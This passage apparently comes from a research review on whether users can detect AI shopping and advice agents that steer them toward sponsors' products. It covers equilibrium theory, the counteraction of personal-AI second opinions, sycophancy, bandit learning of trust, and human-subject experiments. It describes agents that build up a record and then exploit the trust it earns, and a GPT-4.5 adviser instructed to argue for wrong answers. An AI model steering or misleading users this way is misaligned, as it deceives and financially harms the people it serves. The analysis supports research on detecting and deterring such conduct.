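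$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some weighted average of the agents' interests must come within ε of the user's interests, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the agents' interests is their convex hull. No single agent's interests have to be close to the user's, and the user does not need to know the weights.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each tied to a different drug maker. Each model's payoff rises both when the patient recovers and when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two models, one tied to the maker of drug A and the other to the maker of drug B. Drug A suits 60% of patients and B suits the rest. The right drug cures 70% of patients and the wrong one 50%. Each model's payoff is the chance of a cure, plus 0.3 if the doctor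 prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two payoffs is the chance of a cure plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel and ε is zero.

Suppose both models recommend A for everyone. The doctor follows them, and 62% of patients recover. The model tied to B has a payoff of 0.62. If it became honest, the doctor would use it, 70% of patients would recover, 40% would receive B, and its payoff would rise to 0.82, so it switches. The general proof is similar. The two payoffs always add up to twice the cure rate plus 0.3, so whenever the cure rate is below 70%, at least one model gains by becoming honest.

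The biases cancel less completely if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Neither sponsor profits from that, so both want the doctor to prescribe a drug, and the average is biased towards doing so by 0.15. With the best constant, ε is 0.075.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results from this condition, each of which holds in every equilibrium:

- Suppose the user talks to all the agents and reasons perfectly. If a loyal agent could lead the user to the best action, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having that agent.
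- Suppose instead that the user simply reports honest estimates during the conversation and then usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. The user still does nearly as well as with all the agents' information, provided that what the user knows and what the agents know largely overlap. The bound subtracts further amounts for estimation errors and for occasionally picking a worse option.
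- Suppose the user evaluates all the agents, picks the best and uses only that one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no conditions on who knows what.

The guarantee for the less strategic user is weak in practice. With two options, the paper's formulas require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 95% probability, that the user's estimates are within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not prove that. The result for a user who picks one agent is the most useful of the three because it resembles how a company might choose a supplier.

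The experiments mainly test whether a suitable weighted average exists. In one, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent misaligned agents. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single agent. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the restrictions placed on the weights. A simple average did worse than the best single agent on films, so the choice of weights mattered. In survey data, weighted combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

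These results support the idea that independent errors can cancel. They are much weaker evidence about commercial bias, because none of the simulated agents had a sponsor. The error measure also averages over many cases, while the theorems' condition has to hold in every case.

The team also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six agents, in which the user picks one. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and often better. Going from one agent to two usually produced a significant gain.

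### When agents share a sponsor

The cancellation depends on the sponsors being rivals. Suppose the maker of drug A has a stake in both models, so that each gains 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes A. Every weighted average of their payoffs then contains the same 0.3 bonus for A. The best constant is halfway between that bonus and zero, so ε is 0.15. The theorem then guarantees a cure rate of 40%, less than the 62% the doctor would achieve without advice by giving everyone A.

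If both models recommend A to everyone, each gets its highest possible payoff, 0.92, so neither can gain by changing its recommendations. Adding more models with the same sponsor would not change this.

| Who gains from the prescription | ε | Cure rate in the worst equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model has a different sponsor | 0 | 70% |
| Both models gain whenever the doctor prescribes A | 0.15 | 62% |
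| The same, plus a third model with no sponsor | 0 | 70% |
| A's maker pays only the model the doctor uses | theorem does not apply | 70% |

Honest advice from both models is also an equilibrium in the second row, since a model that stopped being honest would lose the doctor to the other. But both models do better in the equilibrium where they promote A, and competition gives neither a reason to leave it.

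The last row matters for shopping agents. Collina and colleagues assume that an agent benefits from the user's action even if the user took another agent's advice. That fits a drug maker with a stake in several models, but many shopping agents would earn a commission only on sales made through them. Each agent then earns nothing if the user chooses its rival, so each will offer slightly better advice than the other until both are honest. A shared commission is therefore less damaging than a shared owner, as long as the user can tell which agent gives better advice.

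Agreement between agents doesn't rule out a shared sponsor. Atakan and colleagues study two experts with identical interests who choose what to investigate before they report. Because both investigate the same thing, a lie by either would contradict the other's report, and the decision maker can respond to a contradiction in a way that punishes both, so they report their findings truthfully. But the experts chose what to investigate, and in at least one equilibrium they get the best result they could have obtained by committing in advance to report honestly.

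The gain to the user can be very small, as it is when the proportions are reversed so that A suits 40 patients in every 100 and B suits 60. Without advice, the doctor gives everyone B and cures 62. Both models, sponsored by A's maker, choose a test that flags all 40 of the patients who need A and 39 of those who need B. They report its results accurately and always agree. A flagged patient is slightly more likely to need A than B, so the doctor prescribes A. The cure rate rises from 62% to 62.2%, while prescriptions of A go from none to 79 in every 100. Two shopping agents could do the same by choosing which features to compare.

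### What the user has to know

In all three theorems, the agents commit to rules for conversation before the user responds. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption because a released model has fixed weights. But an operator can change the model's instructions, or sign a new commission agreement, without releasing a new model. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical models without commitment may become more relevant as agents start to remember users and change over time.

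The user must also know those rules or be able to measure how well each agent performs. A hospital might compare cure rates, but the laptop buyer never learns what a loyal agent would have recommended. In the table's third row, the unsponsored model helps only if the doctor can recognise that its advice is better. If the incentive is hidden and the doctor gets no feedback on which advice was correct, they may see two models that recommend A and one that sometimes disagrees, and follow the majority.

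Competition is also essential. An appendix to the paper shows that offsetting biases are not enough if each agent acts as though the others did not exist.

### Advisers who expect a second opinion

An adviser can also adapt to the user's habit of checking advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows that a user may consult a personal AI assistant afterwards and who can predict what the assistant will say. The user's final decision is a weighted average of their first guess and the advice they receive. The adviser wants that decision to match a target, which may be the truth or whatever suits the adviser.

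The adviser's best recommendation is its target plus two adjustments. One offsets the user's first guess. The other, called counteraction, moves the recommendation away from the assistant's answer by a multiple of the gap between that answer and the target. The multiple is

$$\Delta = \left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{pt}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p},$$

where p is the probability that the user consults the assistant, k is the adviser's weight relative to the user's first guess, and t is the assistant's weight relative to the other two combined.

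Suppose a shop's agent wants a customer to spend $1,000 on a laptop. The customer's first guess is $900, and their personal assistant will say $800. The customer gives the shop's agent the same weight as their own guess, and gives the assistant as much weight as both together, so k and t are both 1. If half of all customers consult an assistant, the multiple is 0.4. The shop's agent therefore says $1,180, which is the $1,000 it wants the customer to spend, plus $100 to offset the first guess, plus 0.4 × $200 to offset the assistant's advice.

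| Customers who consult an assistant | Shop's agent names | Those who don't consult spend | Those who do consult spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | $1,100 | $1,000 | n/a |
| 50% | $1,180 | $1,040 | $920 |
| 90% | $1,377 | $1,138 | $969 |
| all | $1,500 | n/a | $1,000 |

Customers who check the shop agent's advice with an assistant spend less than the shop wants, but those who don't check spend more than they would if nobody checked. If everyone checks, the agent can offset the assistant completely, and the second opinion is worthless. Uncertainty about who will check limits the agent. Unpredictable answers from the assistant also limit it, because it can offset only what it can predict.

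The model assumes that the user gives each adviser a fixed weight, whatever the advisers say. A real user who hears $1,500 from the shop and $800 from their assistant would probably give the shop less weight, so the bottom rows of the table are less believable than the second row.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment, the City Manager Game, with 69 participants who took part for a university course assignment. In each of 32 main rounds, participants forecast a number, such as applications to a city grant programme, received advice and then gave a final forecast. The experimenters wrote the advice in advance and labelled it as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts weighted their own first guess at 0.35, the enterprise AI at 0.37 and the personal AI at 0.28. With those weights, an adviser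 certain that the user would consult the personal AI would move its own recommendation by about 76% of the disagreement.

Small obstacles made people less likely to check the personal AI's advice. Participants obtained it in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see it. They obtained it in 25% of rounds when the codes had ten characters and the time limits were slightly tighter in some rounds. The tasks and their order also changed, so the drop may not be due to the codes alone. Twenty participants never obtained the advice in the ten rounds that required a code, and three obtained it every time.

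The experimenters then tested a simple, benevolent form of counteraction. They set the enterprise recommendation as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so that the average of the two was exactly right. The mean error in final forecasts was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that counteraction helped. Errors remained partly because participants also relied on their own first guesses. The experimenters didn't test an adviser with something to sell, so the evidence supports the model's account of how people combine advice more than its prediction of how advisers will exploit that behavior.

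### Competing for approval

Agents may also compete simply to be the one the user prefers. Developers often train chatbots by showing people two answers and rewarding the one people choose. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models this with one chatbot that knows the answer and another that must invent a plausible one. Each is rewarded only for being chosen. The user has some rough knowledge of the subject and knows that exactly one chatbot is informed.

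Suppose the right price for a laptop is equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,500, and the user's own estimate is always within $250 of it, so the user can rule out any answer further than that from the estimate. In the best equilibrium, the informed chatbot tells the truth, and the other invents prices with the same distribution as the true ones. The user can rule out the invented price, and so knows the right one, 58% of the time. Otherwise both answers are equally likely to be right, so the user picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time overall. If the user's estimate were always within $50, these figures would be 90% and 95%.

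This equilibrium oddly requires the user to favour the answer nearer the extremes of the range when both answers are plausible. If the user chose at random instead, the uninformed chatbot would stick to middling answers, which are the most likely to fit whatever the user already believes. Hörner and Onuchic interpret these middling answers as a form of sycophancy. Favouring the extreme answer doesn't make the user less accurate, since the two are equally likely to be right, but the paper offers no evidence that human evaluators do it.

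The paper also proves that no other procedure, including a longer debate between the chatbots, would identify the informed one more often. An uninformed chatbot that starts with the better reputation should give safer answers than one that users trust less. Researchers could test this prediction by changing what they tell people about each chatbot.

The competition in this model rewards competence, and neither chatbot has a stake in what the user buys. If the informed chatbot earned a commission and named $820 when the right price was $700, its answer would still fall within $250 of the user's estimate 76% of the time. Whether it would take that risk depends on the value of the commission relative to being chosen, which the model leaves out.

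## Theory: how much feedback a user needs to tell loyal agents from steering ones

Most of the models so far assume that the user knows each adviser's bias, or at least how common disloyal advisers are. A user who knows neither has to learn from how purchases turn out. No real user can do this better than an ideal learner, who remembers every outcome and draws the right conclusion from it. Experiments are needed to show how people actually update their beliefs.

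### Estimating a success rate

Suppose the learner wants to know how often an agent's recommendations turn out well. Before any purchases, every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Each outcome then shifts belief towards the rates that would have made it more probable. Statisticians call the resulting spread of beliefs a beta distribution. After g good purchases and b bad ones, its average is

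$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

*Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes the Beta Reputation System, a rating method that uses the same rule. Eight good purchases and two bad ones give an estimated success rate of 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Eighty good and twenty bad give 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. In the opening example, agent A, which never steers, succeeds 80% of the time, and agent B, which steers one purchase in five, succeeds 77% of the time. After 100 purchases, the standard deviation of 4 points is still larger than the 3-point difference between the agents.

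### How many purchases it takes to expose an agent

Start with an easier case. The user knows that an agent is either A or a disloyal agent that steers every purchase and succeeds only 65% of the time. The two are equally likely at first. A good purchase multiplies the odds that the agent is steering by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can work out how much evidence an average purchase adds. If the agent is in fact steering, that amount, the expected log-likelihood ratio, is

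$$0.65\ln\frac{0.65}{0.80}+0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.20}\approx 0.061.$$

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the user needs a total of ln 20, which is about 3.0. That takes 3.0/0.061, or about 50 purchases. For B, the rates to compare are 77% and 80%, and the average purchase adds only 0.0027, so the user needs about 1,100 purchases. At one a week, that would take 21 years.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives the general rule that the number of trials needed grows with one over the square of the gap. B's gap is a fifth as large as the other agent's, so B should need roughly 25 times as many purchases. These figures are averages, and after 1,100 purchases through B, about one user in nine would still think A is the more likely of the two.

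The calculation also assumes that the user knows how well a loyal agent would do. Suppose a less able but loyal agent also succeeds 77% of the time overall. The user could not tell it apart from B from overall success rates alone, however many purchases they made, and would have to look at where the failures occur. If B steers only on hotels, which make up a fifth of purchases, it succeeds 65% of the time on hotels and 80% on everything else, while the less able agent might succeed 77% of the time on both.

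| What the agent might be | Evidence the user looks at | Amount needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, or an agent that always steers | all purchases | 50 purchases |
| A or B | all purchases | 1,100 purchases |
| A or B | all purchases, with one outcome in ten misjudged | 2,000 purchases |
| A or B | hotel bookings only | 50 bookings, or about 250 purchases |
| B, or a loyal agent that succeeds 77% of the time | overall success rate | no amount is enough |
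| B, or a loyal agent that succeeds 77% of the time | hotels and other purchases separately | 320 purchases |
| A or B | whether the same product was on sale for less | 50 price checks |

The last row assumes, using invented rates, that a loyal recommendation misses a cheaper listing of the same product 5% of the time and a steered one misses it 50% of the time. B then misses a cheaper listing in 14% of purchases, against 5% for A, and this difference takes far fewer purchases to detect than the difference in success rates. So a user who checks prices, or knows where an agent earns commission, needs far less evidence than one who only notices whether products work.

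### Choosing among many agents

A user with ten agents may only want to do about as well as if they had followed the best one from the start, without needing to know which agents are loyal. Regret is the difference between the user's total loss and that of the best single agent. Hedge, also known as exponential weights or weighted majority, is a standard rule for keeping regret small.

Let each decision cost between 0 points (good advice) and 1 point (bad advice). Every agent starts with the same weight. After each decision, the user multiplies an agent's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is the loss from that agent's advice and η controls how fast the weights change. The user then picks the next agent at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. With K agents, T decisions and the best choice of η, the expected regret is at most

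$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}T\ln K}.$$

For 10 agents and 100 decisions, the bound is about 11 points. The best η is 0.43, so each piece of bad advice cuts an agent's weight by about a third.

No rule can guarantee much less. If all ten agents decided by coin toss, the luckiest would beat the average by about 8 points in 100 decisions, and the user could not know in advance which agent that would be.

Hedge requires the user to score the advice of all ten agents, including the nine they did not follow. The user can do this for forecasts, such as whether an air fare will fall by Friday, but a shopper who buys one vacuum cleaner doesn't find out how good the other nine recommendations were. Mathematicians call the shopper's situation a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.

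A rule called EXP3 adapts Hedge to this case. It divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that agent, so a lost point counts as ten if the user had only a 10% chance of picking the agent. This makes the estimates right on average but very noisy. The bound becomes

$$\sqrt{2KT\ln K},$$

or about 68 points for the same 10 agents and 100 decisions. Not all of the increase comes from the missing feedback. Seeing one result instead of ten multiplies the bound by √10, or about 3.2, and the remaining factor of two comes from a looser proof.

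According to the textbook, if the agents' success rates are fixed, the user's main difficulty is that they can see only the result of the advice they followed. If they could follow one agent and check another, for example by reading an independent test of the product it recommended, their regret would stop growing with the number of decisions, even if they still saw only one result per decision.

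### What the bounds promise

The bounds are worst-case guarantees, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that they are often pessimistic. A small gap between agents is hard to detect, but choosing the worse agent then loses little per purchase. With only A and B to choose from, a user who chose B for all 100 purchases would expect to lose 3 points compared with using A. If a user plans to test both agents equally and then commit to one, the textbook's formula sets the number of tests at zero when they expect to make fewer than about 1,100 purchases.

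This is reassuring only if the score reflects the harm. In the earlier example, the score would not reflect the hidden overpayment, which averages $7 per purchase and comes to $7,700 over 1,100 purchases.

The guarantee also compares the user's results only with those of the best available agent. If all ten steer, Hedge shifts the user towards the least harmful one, without revealing that a loyal agent would have done better. Each decision also counts for at most one point, so a user who cares about money has to measure losses relative to the largest purchase. This makes the bound weak for someone who buys many kettles and one laptop.

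Agents can also react to the user. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, compare the worst case to a rigged casino, whose owner sets each machine's payout but can't set them all to zero without losing customers. The regret bounds cover payouts fixed in advance, however maliciously. If the owner watches the gambler and adjusts the payouts, regret becomes ambiguous, because a gambler who had always played one machine might have faced different payouts. An agent that builds up credibility before steering, as in Sobel's theory, creates the same problem, since it has a good record only because the user was still undecided.

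### When incentives change

Old evidence becomes less informative when an operator signs a new commission agreement. Suppose an agent has made 400 good purchases and 100 bad ones, then begins to steer every purchase, and its success rate drops to 65%. After 50 more purchases, the beta estimate of its success rate has fallen only from 79.9% to about 78.5%.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts each time a new outcome arrives. If the user keeps 98% of the old evidence at each purchase, the estimate falls to about 70% over the same 50 purchases. But the user then never holds more than 50 purchases' worth of evidence. On average, the odds would level off at about 21 to 1 against an agent that always steers, and at about 1.15 to 1 against B. Forgetting fast enough to catch a sudden change therefore leaves the user with too little evidence to detect mild steering.

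*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a system, Cairn, that halves the weight of a rating every three days. Only new ratings from third parties can keep a score from drifting back to the starting value of 50%. For someone who shops once a week, the whole record would never carry more weight than about 1.25 new ratings. A shared record would need about 255 ratings a day to maintain the weight of 1,100 new ones. Bad ratings fade at the same rate, so an agent with ten bad ratings and no good ones would rise from a score of 8% to 38% after 12 days without a new rating.

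### Agents that compete for influence

The rules so far take the advice as given, but an agent that wants users to rely on it may distort its advice to get a better score. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who forecast yes-or-no events and care about the weight they will receive.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 49% chance that a user will like a hotel, and the user scores the agent by the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome. The agent's expected loss is 0.4998 if it honestly reports 49% but 0.49 if it reports 0%, so it does better to exaggerate. If a second agent is certain that the user will like the hotel, the two honest forecasts would average about 75%, but the user hears 0% and 100% and learns nothing.

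Squaring the difference removes this incentive. The honest report then has an expected loss of about 0.25, while a report of 0% still has an expected loss of 0.49. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty minimises expected loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that, under proper rules, a group of experts also cannot expect to increase their total weight by misreporting together.

If the user's own losses are absolute differences, however, and the experts are strategic, then under mild conditions no weighting rule of the kind the paper studies can bring average regret down to zero. The best rule in the paper guarantees a long-run loss of at most 2.62 times that of the best expert. Typical results may be much better. In a simulation with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the standard rule levelled off at 15% to 20% above the best expert's loss, while the rules that rewarded honesty came within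 about 2% of it.

An agent may care less about its own weight than about its share of the total weight, since that share decides how often the user picks it. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that scoring by squared error then does not ensure honest forecasts under standard rules for updating weights. If all other agents forecast 0% and one agent believes 50%, that agent gains by reporting more than 50%. When the event happens, the others lose weight, so any weight the agent keeps is a larger share of the total.

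Their solution changes each agent's share in proportion to how far its loss is above or below the weighted average. Honesty then maximises an agent's expected share in the next round. This weakens the guarantee to about 30 points for 10 agents and 100 decisions if the user can score every agent. If the user sees only the chosen agent's forecast, the formula gives about 309 points, which guarantees nothing because only 100 are at stake. On real forecasts of American football games, the rules that reward honesty did about as well as comparable standard rules, or slightly worse. But the team gave every rule the same forecasts, so the test did not measure how much manipulation the safeguard prevents.

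These rules still give agents that plan further ahead a small incentive to misreport. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with a lottery, which is rerun for all past events before each decision. For each event, the rule picks one expert at random and may give it a penalty point, with a higher probability the worse its forecast was. The user then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert can therefore improve its chance of being followed in any future round only by lowering its expected loss. The proof assumes that experts believe the events are independent.

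None of this work covers commissions. The experts it studies want to be chosen and don't care what the user buys, whereas an agent that earns $100 by steering a laptop purchase may accept a lower weight in exchange. Proper scoring can stop agents from exaggerating to win users, but whether it stops them from exploiting those users depends on how much future business is worth to the agent.

### One user's purchases and pooled records

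A person who shops once a week could expose an agent that always steers in about a year, provided each purchase has a clear outcome and the agent doesn't change, but nobody will expose B this way. The user's starting belief therefore matters a great deal. If a published audit raised the starting odds of steering from even to 10 to 1, the user would need only about 11 more purchases to reach 20 to 1 if the agent always steers, and about 255 if the agent is B.

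Organisations that make thousands of similar decisions are better placed to learn which agents to trust. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, define miscalibrated trust as regret, meaning the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions. They used past data to train bandit algorithms to indicate when to trust a person or an AI system. On 8,619 diagnoses from colonoscopy videos, doctors with AI assistance were right about 85% of the time, and the best of three algorithms would have been right about 96% of the time. Another algorithm did worse than the doctors, and each dataset had a different best algorithm, so a hospital would have to test them before relying on one. The method also needs immediate and accurate feedback, which Henrique and Santos accept is often missing.

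Shoppers could get similar numbers by pooling their records. If 1,100 people each reported one purchase through B in a week, they would have as much evidence as one of them could gather in 21 years. They could also separate hotels from other purchases, which a single user rarely has enough data to do. But pooling works only if the agent treats all users alike. If B steered every purchase for one-fifth of its users and none for the rest, the pooled success rate would still be 77%, while the steered users would get 65%. Pooled records can reveal such a group only if they include something that sets those users apart, such as whether they compare prices. The pool also has to exclude false reports, since an operator that can add its own ratings can easily hide a three-point gap.

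## Experiments on how people learn which advisers to trust

Experiments can show how close people come to the ideal learner when they judge an adviser by its record. In most of them, a participant takes advice from the same adviser many times and quickly finds out whether the advice was right.

### An adviser whose incentives change

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied a game in which the adviser sometimes gained by helping the player and sometimes by misleading him. Sixteen pairs of men took part, with one man in each pair as the player and the other as the adviser. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser received a better clue, correct 80% of the time, and held up a blue or green card as his advice.

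The player gained a point for each correct bet, lost one for each mistake, and earned a bonus if he finished above 65 points. The adviser earned 20 Swiss francs if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and 10 francs if he finished with 95 to 110. So the adviser had a reason to help until the score reached 35 and then to mislead. If the player saw through this and passed 50, the adviser had a reason to help again. The team told players that advisers had their own incentives, which might change, but did not tell them what the incentives were.

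A player who followed the pie chart alone would win 65% of his bets on average and finish with about 58 points. With an adviser who always passed the clue along, he could win 80% and finish with about 115. The players won 73%, so they gained from the advice on average, even though many advisers sometimes wanted to mislead them. Nine advisers switched between helping and misleading in line with their bonuses, and four helped throughout. The other three gave almost random advice from the start. Their players learned to rely mostly on the pie chart and were the only ones to finish in the 20-franc range.

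To find out how players learned, the team fitted 12 models to their choices. The best was a version of the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which describes a player who tracks three things at once. The first, x₁, is whether the current advice is accurate (1) or not (0). The second, x₂, is the adviser's current tendency to help, and the third, x₃, is how quickly that tendency is changing, or its volatility. In round k,

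$$P(x_1=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_2}},\qquad x_2^{(k)}\sim N\!\left(x_2^{(k-1)},\,e^{\kappa x_3^{(k)}+\omega}\right),\qquad x_3^{(k)}\sim N\!\left(x_3^{(k-1)},\,\vartheta\right),$$

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The adviser's helpfulness drifts from round to round, in larger steps when volatility is high. The numbers κ, ω and ϑ differ between players and describe how each one learns.

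After each round, the player corrects his belief μ at each level i in proportion to the surprise δ from the level below:

$$\Delta\mu_i \propto \frac{\hat\pi_{i-1}}{\pi_i}\,\delta_{i-1}.$$

Here π is precision, the inverse of uncertainty, so a surprise changes a belief more when the player is less sure of it. A player who thinks the adviser's intentions are changing is less sure how helpful the adviser is now, so they learn faster. This model discards old evidence faster when the adviser seems to be changing, whereas the forgetting factor in the previous section discards it at a constant rate.

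The player then combines the advice with the pie chart. If he thinks the advice is accurate with probability a, and the chart gives the advised colour probability c, he acts on the weighted average b = ζa + (1 − ζ)c. He follows the advice with probability

$$\frac{b^{\beta}}{b^{\beta}+(1-b)^{\beta}},$$

where β is larger when the adviser's intentions seem stable. The average player's ζ was 0.39. If such a player thinks the advice is 80% likely to be accurate and the chart gives the advised colour a 35% chance, b is 53%. He follows the advice 69% of the time if β is 8 and 55% of the time if β is 2. Bayes' rule would put the chance of the advised colour at 68%, so he gives the advice too little weight.

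This model explained the players' choices much better than a rule with a constant learning rate. Its estimates also matched the players' own ratings of their advisers, while the simpler rule's estimates did not.

In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from six decks. Some decks matched the outcome 80% of the time and others 20%, which is just as useful to a player who bets against the card. Yet players won only 64% of their bets, about what they would have won using the chart alone. This may mean that people learn more easily about a person with motives than about a source of random errors. But the players also had to keep track of six decks instead of one adviser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of motive.

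In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (2024), Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues had 39 people play a version of the game twice, two weeks apart. On a scale where 1 means that people's scores were the same both times, the reliability of accuracy in the game was 0.61, but most other measures were below 0.5. The reliability of κ was 0.04, or about 0.40 without four unusual participants. This is partly due to the model, because fitting it to simulated players with known values of κ recovered those values poorly.

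As a group, however, participants rated the adviser as more helpful when he really was. The game is therefore fairly good evidence that people notice changes in an adviser's intentions, but poor evidence about who notices them better. Diaconescu and colleagues had reported that κ and ω together explained half of the variation in players' scores on an empathy questionnaire. That result deserves little weight because the study had only 16 players and the measures are unreliable.

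### Honest and dishonest advisers side by side

In that game, a player who lost after following the advice learned about his adviser and his winnings at the same moment. *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (Bellucci, Molter and Park, 2019) separated the two. In the experiment, 31 students tried to pick the higher of two cards with help from eight advisers. An adviser saw only one card and reported its number. Four advisers always told the truth and four always lied. The students believed that the advisers were other participants, but a program produced the advice.

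Knowing one card isn't enough to tell which of the two is higher, so students could lose after honest advice and win after a lie. They won 63.5% of rounds with honest advisers and 56.7% with dishonest ones. After each round they saw both cards, so they knew whether the adviser had lied.

Over 240 rounds, or about 30 per adviser, the students took less and less advice from the liars. Their reliance on honest advisers started high and did not change significantly. The students' own wins and losses had no detectable effect on whose advice they took, so they were responding to honesty and not just to their results.

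But the effect was small. Averaged over the whole game, students took advice from honest advisers about 3 to 10 percentage points more often than from advisers who had lied to them every time.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

A user who gets no feedback can still compare advice with what they already believe. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people can tell better advisers from worse ones this way. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's study came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This kind of trust helps only if the answers that the user and adviser agree on tend to be right.

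A simple calculation shows how much agreement can reveal. Suppose a user answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, an adviser does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

If the user is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. If the user is right half the time, both advisers agree with them equally often, so the user can't tell from agreement which adviser is better. A user who is usually wrong will agree more often with the worse adviser.

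Agreement is also weak evidence of loyalty. An agent that repeats the user's opinions will agree every time. One that steers only hotel bookings can build trust by agreeing about everything else, then use that trust to influence which hotel the user books.

People can also notice when advice is absurd. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants for the dates of historical events and found that they also learned, without feedback, which advisers were better. Someone who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed may still know that it wasn't in 1450. A shopper might catch a similar mistake about a laptop's price, but usually doesn't know enough to notice that the agent has left out a better laptop.

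### AI advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn about AI advisers they can talk to. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

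In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then adopted its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer | Record: always right | Record: half right | Record: always wrong |
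| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, arguing against a confident, correct answer | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, arguing against a confident, correct answer | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, on a question the participant was confident about | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
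| 4: human, on a question the participant was confident about | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the team randomly assigned the 420 participants to receive it or not. With feedback, an adviser with a good record was much more persuasive than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the one with the bad record was slightly more persuasive, but the difference between 38% and 48% could have been due to chance.

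The adviser in the fifth conversation of Experiment 3 was always wrong. The 67% therefore gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, because they had seen the adviser be right four times. Their trust fit the adviser's record, and a disloyal adviser in Sobel's theory builds up and then exploits this kind of trust.

People also relied too much on advisers with bad records. The previous section's rule for estimating success rates gives an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four a 17% chance of being right next time, so the sensible response on a question with two options is to choose the other answer. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants chose the adviser's answer, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance given how unsure they were.

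Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the answer. With feedback, 25% accepted it from a source with a good record and 6% from one with a bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants may therefore learn whether a source is usually right without a relationship with it. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall but did not clearly make people better at learning whom to trust.

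### Trust that starts high

The AI's advice was persuasive from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected participants to distrust it until it had proved itself. In the first conversation of Experiment 1, the always-right adviser persuaded 80% of the participants who disagreed with it, and by the fourth it persuaded 95%. The half-right adviser's success rate fell from 77% to 54%, and the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. These trends did not appear in Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback.

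A good record may still increase an AI's success. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison showed no significant increase from the first conversation to the last. But the AI with a good record argued only for true answers in the first conversation, and did so just half the time in the last. When the team compared the last conversation with first conversations that had the same mix of true and false answers, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%. This is weaker evidence because the team chose the comparison after seeing the data.

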